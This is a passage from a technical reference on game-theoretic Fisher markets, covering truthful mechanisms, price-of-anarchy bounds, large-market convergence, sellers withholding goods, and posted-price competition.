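All these bounds assume that buyers find a Nash equilibrium. The Partial Allocation mechanism described earlier needs no such assumption, because honesty is each buyer's best report whatever the others do. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed it for buyers with any budgets. In this general form, the fraction of the competitive bundle that buyer $i$ keeps is

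$$f_i = \Big(\prod_{k \ne i} \Big(\frac{u_k}{u_k^{-i}}\Big)^{B_k}\Big)^{1/B_i}$$

where $u_k$ is buyer $k$'s competitive utility and $u_k^{-i}$ is what it would be if buyer $i$ were absent.

The guarantee that every buyer keeps at least $1/e$ of their competitive utility comes from a property of the competitive allocation. If we move from it to any other allocation, the buyers' percentage gains and losses, weighted by their budgets, add up to zero or less. Removing buyer $i$ costs that buyer 100% of their utility, so the others' weighted gains can add up to at most $B_i$. The product in the formula is then lowest when all the others gain the same percentage, which gives

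$$f_i \ge \Big(1 + \frac{B_i}{B - B_i}\Big)^{-(B-B_i)/B_i}.$$

This bound is 1/2 for two buyers with equal budgets, and it falls towards $1/e$ as buyer $i$'s share of the money shrinks. A market with a single good meets the bound exactly. With ten equal buyers, each keeps 39% of their tenth, so 61% of the good is wasted (calculation made for this reference). That is a large loss to ensure honesty in a market where nobody could have gained by lying.

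Whether the waste is worthwhile depends on the market. In the running market, the mechanism gives each buyer 7.69, less than the 8.38 each gets from strategic bidding. In the Leontief market with needs (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), it gives each buyer 2/3, also less than the 3/4 each gets when both misreport. But if $n$ Leontief buyers each want a different good, no buyer's presence reduces what the others get, so the mechanism lets each keep their whole good, while the reporting game might leave them with $1/n$ of it (calculations made for this reference). Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta object that many organisers can't leave goods unallocated.

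Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel prove that with $n$ buyers, no truthful mechanism can guarantee every buyer more than a fraction $(n+1)/(2n)$ of their competitive utility. This bound is 3/4 for two buyers and approaches 1/2 as the number of buyers grows.

The proof gives each of the $n$ buyers a special good, worth $kn+1$ to that buyer and 1 to everyone else, and adds $kn$ ordinary goods worth 1 to everybody. In the competitive equilibrium, each buyer gets their special good and $k$ ordinary ones. If one buyer instead claims to value all goods equally, the equilibrium for the reported values gives that buyer their special good and all the ordinary ones. A mechanism that guarantees each buyer a fraction $\rho$ of their competitive utility must then give this buyer about a fraction $\rho$ of these goods. It can't distinguish the special good from the ordinary ones, so the buyer's true utility is about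 $2\rho kn$. For truthful reporting to be optimal, the mechanism must give each buyer at least this much when they all report truthfully. It can't give every buyer more than the competitive utility of $kn+k+1$, so for large $k$, $\rho$ can be at most $(n+1)/(2n)$.

Bei and colleagues extend this limit to mechanisms that let buyers gain a limited amount by lying. A deterministic mechanism that caps the incentive ratio at $2^{1-c}$ can't guarantee buyers more than $2^{-c}$ of their competitive utility. The intermediate versions of Partial Allocation guarantee $e^{-c}$. At $c = 1/2$, for example, a buyer under Partial Allocation can gain at most 41% by lying and keeps at least 61% of their competitive utility, while no deterministic mechanism with the same cap can guarantee more than 71%.

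A truthful mechanism can waste much less when many buyers compete for each good. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel also propose a truthful mechanism for linear buyers with equal budgets, in which each buyer gets part of just one good. It raises the prices of over-demanded goods until every buyer can be matched to a good that gives them the best value for money. If each buyer has one unit of money and every competitive price is at least 100, buyers keep at least 99% of their competitive utility. The motivating case was the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

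### The bounds side by side

The table gives worst-case losses as the best achievable welfare divided by equilibrium welfare. In the total-utility column, budgets are equal and each buyer values the whole supply at 1. The entries in that column for linear reports, Leontief buyers in the trading post and the two honest outcomes were derived for this reference. The trading-post entries assume that at least two buyers want each good.

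| Game | Utilities | Loss in total utility | Loss in Nash social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium, honest buyers | CES | order $\sqrt n$ | 1 (none) |
| Reporting game | Linear | order $\sqrt n$ | at most 2, can approach 1.445 |
| Reporting game | Cobb-Douglas | order $\sqrt n$ | at most 2 |
| Reporting game | Leontief | order $n$ | up to $n$ |
| Trading post | Linear | order $\sqrt n$ | at most 2, can approach 1.445 |
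| Trading post | Any concave | order $\sqrt n$ | at most 2 |
| Trading post with minimum bid | Leontief | order $\sqrt n$ | at most $1+\epsilon$ |
| Partial Allocation, honest buyers | CES | order $\sqrt n$ | at most $e \approx 2.72$ |

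## When many buyers restore the competitive outcome

Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta's guarantee that linear misreports reduce Nash social welfare by at most half does not depend on the number of buyers. Economists have long expected large markets to do better, because a buyer with a small share of the money should have little effect on prices, but whether they do depends on what the buyer is small relative to.

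### The old argument

*The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) studies economies in which people trade goods they own. A consumer can usually gain by announcing something other than their competitive demand. This gain shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows if the economy grows by adding exact copies of its existing consumers (replication), or if the growing economies approach a limit where equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes.

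Even with a thousand buyers, a small change in one buyer's report can make prices jump. If all of them want left and right shoes in equal numbers, any split of the money between the two prices clears the market. If one buyer then claims to need slightly more left shoes than right, right shoes are in excess supply and all the money goes to left shoes (example constructed for this reference).

The theorem limits what one person can gain when nobody else changes their behaviour, but it does not rule out other equilibria in which everybody misreports. According to Cole and Tao's summary, Matthew Jackson and Alejandro Manelli (1997) later showed that equilibrium allocations themselves converge to the competitive one under some regularity assumptions. Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, compared Postlewaite and Roberts' justification with others and argued that they complement each other.

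*From Nash to Walras via Shapley-Shubik* (2003), by Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos, uses a variant of the trading-post game to derive the existence of competitive equilibrium from Nash's theorem that games have equilibria. The proof needs no fictitious player who sets prices, and no "generalized game", in which one player's choice restricts what the others may do. Plaut notes that trading-post equilibria have few good properties in general, but converge to the price-taking outcome as the number of agents goes to infinity.

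### Copies of the running market

We can replicate the market in the running example by splitting each buyer into $N$ copies, each with the original's tastes and a budget of $10/N$. The competitive prices remain (10, 10), and the copies of each buyer together still get a utility of 10.

In the trading post with one copy of each, both buyers bid on both goods and get 8.38. Now suppose all copies bid only on their favourite good. Each then holds $1/N$ of it. For a copy of buyer 1, another unit of money on good 1 is worth the bang per buck times one minus the share held, and this must be at least what the unit would bring on good 2:

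$$\frac{10}{10}\Big(1 - \frac1N\Big) \ \ge\ \frac{3}{10}\,(1 - 0).$$

This holds when $N$ is at least 10/7, so two copies are enough. With $N = 2$, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.3, and each pair of copies gets the competitive payoff of 10 (calculation made for this reference).

With two or more copies, this is also the only equilibrium. Copies of the same buyer make the same bids at given prices, so none holds more than half of any good. A copy of buyer 1 would therefore bid on good 2 only if good 1 cost at least 1.67 times as much. A copy of buyer 2 would bid on good 1 only if it cost at most 0.6 times as much as good 2, so at those prices only copies of buyer 1 would bid on good 1. They would spend at most 10 of the 20 units of money on it, so it could not be the more expensive good. The same argument with the roles reversed covers buyer 2 (derived for this reference).

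If buyers value their second good at a fraction $r$ of their first, they specialise only if there are $N \ge 1/(1-r)$ copies of each buyer. With weights of (10, 9) and (9, 10), that means ten copies. But buyers in such a market have less to gain from the competitive outcome, since with one copy of each they already get a payoff of 9.53, compared with the competitive payoff of 10 (calculations made for this reference).

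In the reporting game, replicating the buyers removes the wide range of equilibria with identical reports. With one copy of each buyer, a buyer's payoff could be anywhere between 6.5 and 11.05. With two copies, each good is a best buy for two honest buyers, so by Adsul and colleagues' condition there is only one symmetric equilibrium, and it has the competitive payoffs. At prices of (5, 15), for example, both copies of buyer 1 would want the whole of good 1. Honest reports are now an equilibrium too, because a copy who moves money from good 1 to good 2 loses utility at a rate of at least 0.5 and gains at most 0.3 (calculated for this reference).

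### Copies who can keep their money

When buyers value cash, the running market has an equilibrium only if there are at least two copies of each buyer. With $N$ copies of each, the copies of buyer 1 compete with each other for good 1 and stop adding money when the price reaches $10(1 - 1/N)$. The price of each good is 5 with two copies, 9 with ten and 9.9 with a hundred. The goods go to the right buyers in every case, and the sellers' revenue climbs back towards 20 as $N$ grows (calculations made for this reference).

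Mehta and colleagues prove a general result for linear utilities. If a market contains $N$ copies of every buyer, then at any Nash equilibrium $s^*$ of the money-withholding game

$$W(s^*) \ \ge\ \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N+1}\Big)\, W(B),$$

where $W(B)$ is welfare when everyone brings all their money. One copy gives the earlier bound of 1/2. Nine copies guarantee 90% and 99 copies guarantee 99%.

The proof relies on the fact that one copy can raise prices only slightly. If all buyers brought a fraction $\delta$ more money, all prices would rise by exactly that fraction. If only the $N$ copies of one buyer do so, prices rise by at most $\delta$, because less money from the others never raises a price. Prices are the same whether the extra money comes from all $N$ copies or from one. So if the copies initially spend equal amounts, one copy can bring a fraction $N\delta$ more money and raise prices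 by at most $\delta$.

The rest of the argument, in outline, goes as follows:

1. Suppose a copy keeps some cash at the equilibrium, and let $\beta$ be their bang per buck. Spending a fraction $N\delta$ more would cost them $N\delta$ per unit of money now spent, and would bring about $\beta(N-1)\delta$ in extra utility, because the higher prices eat up the remainder. Since this can't pay, $\beta$ is at most $N/(N-1)$.
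2. A good that this copy would have had in the competitive equilibrium is therefore worth at most $N/(N-1)$ times its price to them. Whoever holds it now values it at no less than its price, since otherwise they would have kept the cash. At most a fraction $1/N$ of its value is lost.
3. Copies who bring all their money face prices no higher than the competitive ones. The extra utility they get from the goods they buy makes up for those they no longer get.
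4. Total utility from goods is therefore at least $1 - 1/N$ of the competitive total $\sum_i \hat u_i$, which gives $W(s^*) \ge (1-1/N)\sum_i \hat u_i + \sum_i B_i$.
5. Every buyer could also have brought all their money and bought their competitive bundle, so $W(s^*) \ge \sum_i \hat u_i + \sum_i s^*_i$. Taking $N/(N+1)$ of the inequality in step 4 and $1/(N+1)$ of this one gives the theorem.

The theorem gives a lower bound on welfare but no upper bound, and competition also removes the welfare gains that withholding can bring. In the earlier example where a rich buyer valued the only good at 50, withholding raised total welfare to 2,140, from 548 when buyers take prices as given. With ten copies of each buyer, the rich copies compete with each other, the price rises from 10 to 45.2, and welfare falls back to 590 (calculations made for this reference).

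### A bound for markets that are not replicas

Real markets do not consist of exact copies. Cole and Tao instead measure the size of a Fisher market by

$$L = \frac{\sum_i B_i}{\max_i B_i},$$

the total money divided by the largest budget. With equal budgets, $L$ is the number of buyers. They prove that the price of anarchy of the reporting game is at most $e^{m/L}$, where $m$ is the number of goods. A market with 10 goods and 1,000 equal buyers loses at most about 1%.

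The bound applies to Nash social welfare, and also to the sum of utilities if each buyer's utility is scaled so that their competitive utility is proportional to their budget. The baseline is the outcome under honest reporting. Cole and Tao consider the best possible allocation too demanding a standard because there may be no prices that lead to it.

The theorem requires both true and reported utilities to be concave, continuous and monotone, to double when the bundle doubles, and to satisfy gross substitutes. Demand must also be unique at positive prices, unless utilities are linear. These conditions cover Cobb-Douglas utilities and CES utilities with positive $\rho$, but not Leontief utilities.

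The proof uses the dual problem from the first section, whose minimum is at the competitive prices.

1. Take buyer $i$ out of the market. By gross substitutes, no price rises. Put the buyer back with any report, and no price falls, while the prices add up to $B_i$ more than before. So if buyer $i$ switches from their equilibrium report to an honest one, no price rises by more than $B_i$.
2. An honest buyer therefore does at least as well as they would if every equilibrium price were higher by the largest budget, $B_{\max}$.
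3. These raised prices add up to $B + mB_{\max}$, where $B$ is the total money. The dual function, which adds the sum of prices to the budget-weighted logarithms of the buyers' best utilities at those prices, can't be lower there than at the competitive prices, which add up to $B$. The weighted logarithms of utility are therefore at most $mB_{\max}$ below their competitive level.
4. In a Nash equilibrium, no buyer gains by switching to honesty, so equilibrium utilities are at least this good. Dividing by $B$ gives $m/L$, the logarithm of the bound.

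Large auctions need an extra assumption. Suppose one item is for sale and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder with a low value bids an enormous amount and a bidder with a high value bids zero, neither can gain by changing their bid, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The problem remains however many times the item and the bidders are copied, because there are exactly as many low-value bidders as items, and one more serious bid would raise the price to their enormous bids. Cole and Tao remove such equilibria by making the number of items random, so that there is sometimes an item to spare. Their result for Fisher markets needs no randomness. They extend it to buyers who choose reports with a learning algorithm, but the organiser must then set minimum prices, and the exponent doubles.

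For linear utilities, the constant bound of 2 is stronger than $e^{m/L}$ unless $L$ is more than about 1.44 times the number of goods. A large number of buyers is therefore not enough to restore the competitive outcome if the number of goods grows with it. The market that lost 31% in the previous section can have a million buyers, but it then has nearly as many goods, and most buyers face little competition for the goods they want.

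### Small in relation to what?

In the tight example for the incentive ratio, the manipulator nearly doubles their utility while holding a vanishing share of the money. The rival holds almost all of it, so the market is not large by Cole and Tao's measure. Splitting the rival into many identical buyers makes the market large without changing the manipulator's gain. For example, suppose there are two goods and 100 buyers, the manipulator and 99 identical rivals, each with 1% of the money. Cole and Tao's theorem then limits the loss to about 2%, but the manipulator can still raise their utility by 98%.

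The two results are compatible because Nash social welfare weights each buyer by their budget. A buyer with 1% of the money can double their utility without changing the weighted average much. But the buyer still has just as strong an incentive to lie, because nobody else wants the cheap good.

Chen and colleagues prove that the possible gain falls linearly as the buyer's largest share of any good falls. The proof of the factor of 2 bounds the manipulator's gain by the total fall in prices, which is at most the manipulator's budget. But a lower price helps the manipulator only on the part of the good they buy. If they end up with at most a fraction $h$ of any good that has become cheaper, their new bundle costs at most $1 + h$ times their budget at the honest prices, and their utility rises by at most that factor (derived for this reference).

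Replicating the whole market, including the manipulator, lowers this share. In the table, one copy of the manipulator lies as profitably as possible and all other buyers are honest (calculations made for this reference).

| Copies of each buyer | Number of buyers | Manipulator's share of the money | Manipulator's honest share of the cheap good | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
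| 2 | 200 | 0.5% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 2.6% |

A buyer here has much less incentive to lie about their preferences when one rival shares their tastes than when 99 rivals have different tastes. Colluding buyers should be counted as a single buyer. Chen and colleagues prove that a coalition whose largest share of any good is $h$ can multiply its utility by at most $1/(1-h)$, so a coalition that gets no more than a tenth of any good can gain at most about 11%.

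Shares also give a sharper welfare bound for linear utilities, in both the reporting game and the trading post. The proof that strategic behaviour costs at most a factor of 2 allowed each buyer's switch to honesty to raise the cost of their competitive bundle by the buyer's whole budget. Since the buyer pays the higher price only on the share they buy, the loss in Nash social welfare is at most a factor of

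$$1 + \sum_i \frac{B_i}{B}\, \max_j x^*_{ij},$$

where $x^*_{ij}$ is the share of good $j$ that buyer $i$ gets in the competitive equilibrium. The added term is the average, weighted by budget, of each buyer's largest share of any good. It is never more than $m/L$, so this bound is always at least as good as Cole and Tao's. For $N$ copies of the running market it is $1 + 1/N$ (derived for this reference).

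### Leontief buyers keep their bad equilibrium

The equilibrium in which all Leontief buyers report needing every good in equal amounts still exists, because the earlier argument for it works for any number of buyers.

If the two Leontief buyers with equal budgets who need the goods in amounts (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) are each split into $N$ copies, each copy gets $1/(2N)$ of each good under uniform reports. Its utility is then $0.75/N$, compared with $1/N$ under honest reports, so the loss is 25% for every $N$ (calculation made for this reference). In the market where ten Leontief buyers each want a different good, the loss also stays the same with a thousand copies of each buyer. Cole and Tao likewise note that with Leontief utilities, the price of anarchy can be at least the number of goods however large $L$ is.

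A buyer's influence on prices does not shrink as this market grows either. If each of the ten buyers is split into a thousand copies with 0.001 units of money each, a single copy who switches to an honest report still raises the price of their good from 1 to 10 and gains nothing from it.

In the two-good market, one buyer could gain by lying to an honest rival. With two or more copies of each buyer, no copy can gain by lying when all the others are honest, so replication adds an honest equilibrium alongside the uniform one (derived for this reference).

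The uniform equilibrium is also easy to leave. If a single copy of buyer 1 switches to an honest report, its utility stays the same. If a copy of buyer 2 then switches too, the utility of both copies rises from $0.75/N$ to $1/N$. The buyers who still report uniformly take a fixed fraction of every good, so the honest copies in effect have a smaller market to themselves. Two honest copies of each buyer are enough to make honesty stable among the four of them (derived for this reference). In a large Leontief market, the bad equilibrium therefore lasts only as long as buyers keep submitting false reports that don't benefit them.

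## Sellers who hold back goods

So far, every seller has brought their whole stock to market, as Mehta and colleagues assume sellers who want only money will do. This holds for a seller who takes the price as given, but a sole seller who sees that scarcity raises the price may earn more by holding goods back, for example by offering half as much if the price then more than doubles. The sellers in this section choose only quantities, and prices still clear the market, whereas those in *RARE* (2026) set the prices themselves.

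### How revenue depends on the amount offered

Suppose all buyers have the same CES tastes, with weight $a_j$ on good $j$, and $B$ units of money between them. The seller of good $k$ offers a quantity $s_k \le 1$. Buyers with the same tastes buy goods in the same proportions, so we can treat them as a single buyer who ends up with everything on offer. In the Eisenberg-Gale program, a good's price is the budget times the good's marginal utility, divided by total utility. This gives

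$$p_j = B\,\frac{a_j\, s_j^{\rho-1}}{\sum_k a_k s_k^{\rho}}.$$

Multiplying by the quantity offered gives seller 1's share of all spending:

$$\frac{p_1 s_1}{B} = \frac{a_1 s_1^{\rho}}{\sum_k a_k s_k^{\rho}}.$$

When seller 1 offers less, $s_1^\rho$ and seller 1's share of the money both shrink if $\rho$ is positive and grow if $\rho$ is negative. For Cobb-Douglas buyers the share is always $a_1$. The table shows an example with two equally weighted goods and 20 units of money, where each seller starts with a revenue of 10. Seller 1 then halves the supply of good 1 while seller 2 offers everything (formula and figures derived for this reference).

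| Buyers' utilities | Seller 1's share of spending | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ($\rho = 1$) | 0.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| $\rho = 1/2$ | 0.41 | 16.57 | 11.72 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| $\rho = -1$ | 0.67 | 26.67 | 6.67 |
| Leontief | 1 | 40 | 0 |

With substitutes, buyers replace some of the missing good 1 with good 2, which raises the price of good 2 and takes money away from seller 1. With complements, good 2 becomes less useful when there is less of good 1 to go with it, so its price falls and the money buyers save on it goes to seller 1.

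### Substitutes: nothing to gain, sometimes nothing to lose

For substitutes, the result doesn't depend on buyers having the same tastes. If the goods are weak gross substitutes and buyers spend all their money, no seller gains by offering less (derived for this reference, for CES buyers):

1. Suppose a seller offers less and some price falls. Let good $j$ be the one whose price falls the most, to a fraction $\lambda$ of its old level.
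2. If every price had fallen to that fraction, buyers would want $1/\lambda$ times as much of everything. The other prices are at least that high, and higher prices elsewhere never reduce demand for good $j$. Buyers therefore want more of good $j$ than before, but there is no more of it. So no price can fall. (Linear buyers can be indifferent between goods, so for them the argument has to treat all the goods with the largest fall as a group.)
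3. The other sellers offer the same quantities at prices that are no lower, so they receive at least as much as before. All the sellers together still receive $B$, which means the seller who cut supply receives no more.

The argument also applies to cartels and to a seller who owns several goods or part of one. Mehta and colleagues' assumption is therefore harmless for the utilities in their welfare theorem, at least once buyers have decided how much money to bring.

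However, a seller can sometimes hold back most of a good without earning less. In the running market, buyer 1 spends all 10 units of money on good 1, and seller 1 earns 10, as long as seller 1 offers at least 0.3 of the good. Any pair of offers between 0.3 and 1 is an equilibrium between the two sellers. In the worst of these, each buyer gets a utility of 3 instead of 10. If the sellers had even a slight use for unsold goods, offering everything would no longer be an equilibrium (calculations made for this reference).

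In *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding*, sellers can choose which buyers get their goods, and they withhold nothing either. A seller's revenue from each buyer follows the linear version of the share formula, with $a_k s_k$ replaced by the utility each seller provides, so offering more always brings in more money. The sellers' choice of buyers can still lower welfare, but Li and Tang prove that the Nash social welfare at the sellers' equilibrium is at least $1 - \Delta$ times its maximum, where $\Delta$ is the largest share of any buyer's budget that goes to one seller in the competitive equilibrium. If no seller gets more than a tenth of any buyer's money, the loss is at most 10%. In the running market each buyer spends everything with one seller, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the lower bound is zero.

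### Complements: a race to offer less

In the table's row for $\rho = -1$, when seller 1 halves the supply of good 1, seller 1's revenue rises from 10 to 13.33, seller 2's falls to 6.67, and the buyers lose a third of their utility. If seller 2 then halves the supply of good 2, both sellers earn 10 again, but the buyers get half of each good and half their original utility. Neither seller will return to full supply alone, because that would cut that seller's own revenue to 6.67.

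The sellers will keep cutting their offers below a half, because whatever the other seller does, a smaller offer always brings in a larger share of the money, until the offer reaches zero and there is nothing to sell. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which both goods are on sale. If each seller had to offer at least 1% of their stock, both would offer exactly 1%. They would each earn 10, the same as if they sold everything, but the buyers would lose 99% of their utility (calculations made for this reference).

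This can happen even when buyers have different tastes. In the earlier Leontief market, buyers have budgets of 2/3 and 1/3 and need the goods in amounts (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Honest reports gave prices of (1, 0), so seller 2 earned nothing. If seller 2 withholds a tenth of good 2, its price rises to 0.23 and seller 2 earns about 20% of all the money. Buyer 1's utility rises from 1 to 1.1 because good 1 is now cheaper, and buyer 2's falls to 0.8 (calculation made for this reference).

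Competition between sellers of the same good can stop the race. Suppose $N$ sellers each own an equal part of every good, or each good has its own $N$ sellers. One who offers less raises the price for all of them but gives up their own sales. If buyers have identical tastes and spend a fraction $w$ of their money on a good, full supply is an equilibrium among separate groups of sellers as long as every good has

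$$N \ge 1 + |\rho|\,(1 - w).$$

With $\rho = -1$ and two equally popular goods, two sellers of each good are enough to make holding back goods unprofitable. With $\rho = -10$, six of each are needed. For Leontief buyers no number is enough, because if one good is even slightly scarce, all the buyers' money goes to that good (derived for this reference).

The race also depends on buyers moving their money after they see how much is on sale. In a trading post where bids and offers arrive at the same time, the only seller of a good receives all the money bid on it, however much they bring, so holding back goods neither helps nor hurts them. If several sellers share a post, each receives money in proportion to the amount they bring, so they all bring everything they have.

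### Sellers who can use what they keep

Economists have studied strategic supply mostly in markets where sellers also consume. In Gabszewicz and Vial's (1972) *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*, firms choose how much to produce, as in Cournot's model, and consumers then trade at market-clearing prices, which they take as given. Economists call the result a Cournot-Walras equilibrium, after Cournot and Léon Walras, the founder of general equilibrium theory.

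*Three Models of Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal, 2012) describes two problems with the model. Only relative prices matter in such an economy, so a firm's most profitable output can depend on the unit in which the modeller measures prices. The firm's owners may also care more about what they can consume than about profit. *Equilibres de Cournot-Walras dans une économie d'échange* (Codognato and Gabszewicz, 1991) avoids both problems by replacing firms with a few large traders who own one good. Each offers part of it, consumes the rest and spends the proceeds on other goods to maximise utility. In the paper's example, the outcome approaches the competitive one as the number of traders grows. Fisher sellers avoid both problems more simply, because they want money itself and its total amount is fixed.

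A related model, bilateral oligopoly, has two goods, one of which can serve as money. Some traders own only the first good, others own only the second, and both sides trade strategically through a trading post. *An introduction to perfect and imperfect competition via bilateral oligopoly* (Dickson and Tonin, 2021) compares the models in one example. Two sellers each own 3 units of the good, and two buyers each have 5 units of money. Everyone values both the good and money.

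| Who acts strategically | Price | Sold by each seller | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (competitive) | 0.62 | 2.38 | 1.95 | 7.84 |
| Sellers only (Cournot-Walras) | 1.29 | 1.71 | 3.04 | 6.46 |
| Both sides at once | 0.78 | 1.44 | 2.06 | 7.16 |

The sellers hold back the good partly because they have their own use for it. But even if they wanted only money, each would still offer only 2 of their 3 units (calculation made for this reference), because these buyers spend less on the good in total when it becomes cheap. They keep the rest of their money, which Fisher buyers never do.

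Timing also matters when Dickson and Tonin replace the buyers with many small ones who cannot affect the price. If everyone moves at once, sellers offer 2 units each at a price of 1. The Cournot-Walras outcome appears only if sellers commit to their offers before buyers bid. This partly answers the 1980 objection by Okuno, Postlewaite and Roberts that the Cournot-Walras model assumes, rather than explains, that some traders take prices as given.

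In a bilateral oligopoly, traders offer less when the goods are closer substitutes, a result by Bloch and Ferrer that *On Taxation Policy in Strategic Bilateral Exchange* (Yebarth, 2025) reviews. The effect is the opposite in a Fisher market. With two traders on each side who own one unit each, and equal weights on both goods, each trader offers 0.41 units when $\rho = -1$, a third for Cobb-Douglas utilities and 0.2 when $\rho = 1/2$. The competitive amount is 0.5 in every case (calculations made for this reference). These traders can consume what they keep, which is more attractive when the goods are close substitutes. Fisher sellers have no use for unsold goods, so they care only about how much of the buyers' money they receive.

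The existence of Cournot-Walras equilibria is hard to guarantee in general, because the competitive price can jump when a large trader changes their offer. Dickson and Tonin list existence proofs for particular cases, such as small traders with Cobb-Douglas utilities. For linear exchange economies, Bonnisseau and Florig (2003) prove in *Existence and optimality of oligopoly equilibria in linear exchange economies* that in almost all cases competitive behaviour is an equilibrium once there is a large enough finite number of copies of every trader. The running market needed only two copies when its buyers acted strategically.

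In bilateral oligopoly, the price depends smoothly on bids and offers as long as there is some trade, and equilibria with trade exist under fairly general conditions. But Julien (2021), in *Noncooperative Oligopoly Equilibrium in Markets with Hierarchical Competition*, notes that no trade is always an equilibrium when everyone moves at once, since an offer is pointless if nobody bids. Sometimes it is the only equilibrium. In a linear example that Yebarth reviews, $n$ traders on each side value a unit of their own good at $\beta$ and a unit of the other good at 1, and they trade only if $\beta \le (n-1)/n$. With two traders on each side and $\beta = 0.6$, everyone keeps their own good and gets a utility of 0.6, although a full exchange would give everyone 1.

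A tax can restore trade in this example by rewarding larger offers. The government takes a fraction of each trader's stock before trading. After trading, it gives the goods taken from each side to traders on the other side, in proportion to how much each of them offered. With $\beta = 0.6$ and two traders on each side, a tax of about 9% is enough to make full exchange an equilibrium (calculation made for this reference).

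Without such a policy, strategic trade is usually inefficient. *Existence and optimality of Cournot-Nash equilibria in a bilateral oligopoly* shows that in markets with both large and small traders, an equilibrium is Pareto efficient only if its allocation is competitive. Withholding is more wasteful in a Fisher market because nobody consumes the goods that the sellers keep.

### Rewarding buyers for choosing an equilibrium

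Sellers can also influence prices without holding back goods. Some equilibria of the reporting game give buyers the same payoffs but have different prices, so sellers can reward buyers for choosing a particular one. Adsul and colleagues have in mind markets such as one where two large carmakers buy from many suppliers.

The paper's example has two buyers with 10 units of money each and four goods. The true weights are (4, 3, 2, 1) for buyer 1 and (1, 2, 3, 4) for buyer 2. The prices printed in the paper break its own conditions for an equilibrium, because buyer 1 would get better value from good 3 than from good 2, which the buyers share. The prices (7, 6, 4, 3) and (7, 6, 5, 2) meet the conditions. In each case, both buyers report the prices as their weights. Buyer 1 gets good 1 and half of good 2, and buyer 2 gets the rest, so the payoffs are 5.5 and 8. Seller 3 earns 4 and seller 4 earns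 3 in the first equilibrium, and they earn 5 and 2 in the second. Across all the equilibria with these payoffs, seller 3's revenue ranges from 3.64 to 5.45 (calculations made for this reference).

The buyers are indifferent between these equilibria, so even a small reward from seller 3 could decide which one they choose. But seller 4 loses exactly what seller 3 gains when the prices change from (7, 6, 4, 3) to (7, 6, 5, 2), and would offer up to that amount to prevent the change. If the two sellers bid against each other, most of that amount could go to the buyers. The reward would have to be something other than cash, which is worthless to these buyers after the market closes.

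Seller 3 also has to persuade both buyers at once. If only buyer 1 switches to the report (7, 6, 5, 2), the price of good 3 rises to 4.76, but buyer 1's payoff falls from 5.5 to at most 5.14 and buyer 2's falls from 8 to about 6.2 (calculated for this reference). In a market with only two goods, such as the running example, each pair of equilibrium payoffs has only one corresponding pair of prices, so a seller who wants a higher price has to compensate a buyer for a real loss.

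## Sellers who post prices

When sellers hold back goods, the price adjusts until everything on offer sells. Many real sellers set a price instead, and then supply and demand may not match. If seller 1 in the running example charges 12 for good 1, buyer 1 can afford only five sixths of it, and the rest stays unsold. If seller 1 charges 5 while seller 2 charges 20, both buyers want all of good 1. A model of posted prices therefore needs rules for who gets a good when demand exceeds supply and what the other buyers buy instead.

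### Price competition with fixed budgets

In the textbook model of price competition, which Joseph Bertrand proposed in 1883, sellers offer identical goods and can serve any number of customers. Everybody buys from the cheapest seller, so even two sellers undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production, which is the competitive price.

Fisher sellers have no production costs, so undercutting would push their prices to zero if their supply weren't fixed. Suppose two sellers each own one unit of the same good, and the buyers have 20 units of money. The competitive price is 10. If one seller charges 10, the other earns less by charging 9, because it has only one unit to sell. If it charges 12, it earns the 10 units of money the buyers have left, the same as if it charged 10. Francis Edgeworth found that price competition between sellers with limited capacity may have no equilibrium,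 because a seller whose rival has sold out can often earn more from the remaining customers by raising its price. In this example, those customers have a fixed sum to spend, so a higher price doesn't raise the seller's revenue.

*RARE* points out that budgets also link the sellers' revenues, because money a buyer spends on one good is no longer available for the others. Once buyers spend their entire budgets, a seller can earn more only if other sellers earn less.

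In the running market, neither seller can gain by changing its price if both prices are between 10 and 33.33. Seller 1 already receives all of buyer 1's money. To attract buyer 2 as well, seller 1 would have to charge less than 0.3 times the price of good 2. That price would be below 10, so seller 1 would earn less than before even if it sold the whole good. If both sellers charge 33.33, each buyer gets 30% of their favourite good and a utility of 3, the same as in the worst equilibrium when sellers withhold goods (calculations made for this reference).

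### Who gets a scarce good

Li and Tang let each seller own one or more goods and choose a price and a priority order for each good. The price may differ between buyers. The priority order determines whom the seller serves first if there isn't enough for everybody. A seller who cares only about today's sales would put the buyers who pay most at the top, but sellers can choose any order and may rank buyers equally.

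Each buyer spends on the good with the highest bang per buck until it runs out or the seller turns them away, then moves on to the next best. They stop when they run out of money or there is nothing left to buy. In the standard model, by contrast, buyers demand only the goods with the highest bang per buck, even if there is not enough supply.

An allocation is stable if all buyers stay within their budgets, buy only goods they value, and have no reason to complain about any good of which they hold less than the full supply. A buyer has no reason to complain if

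- they have spent their whole budget on goods that give at least as much bang per buck, or
- the good has sold out to buyers whom the seller ranks at least as high.

Li and Tang prove that a stable allocation always exists by adapting the procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley designed to match students with colleges. Buyers apply for goods in order of value for money, and sellers turn away the applicants with the lowest priority when a good runs short.

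The same prices can lead to several stable allocations. Suppose two goods cost 1 each and two buyers have 1 unit of money each. Buyer 1 likes both goods equally, and buyer 2 wants only good 2. Both goods sell if buyer 1 picks good 1, but if buyer 1 picks good 2, buyer 2 gets nothing and good 1 stays unsold. Li and Tang assume that the market ends up at a stable allocation with the highest total revenue. They can justify this assumption when sellers treat all buyers alike, because for every stable allocation there is a revenue-maximising one that sells at least as much of every good, so no seller would object to the change.

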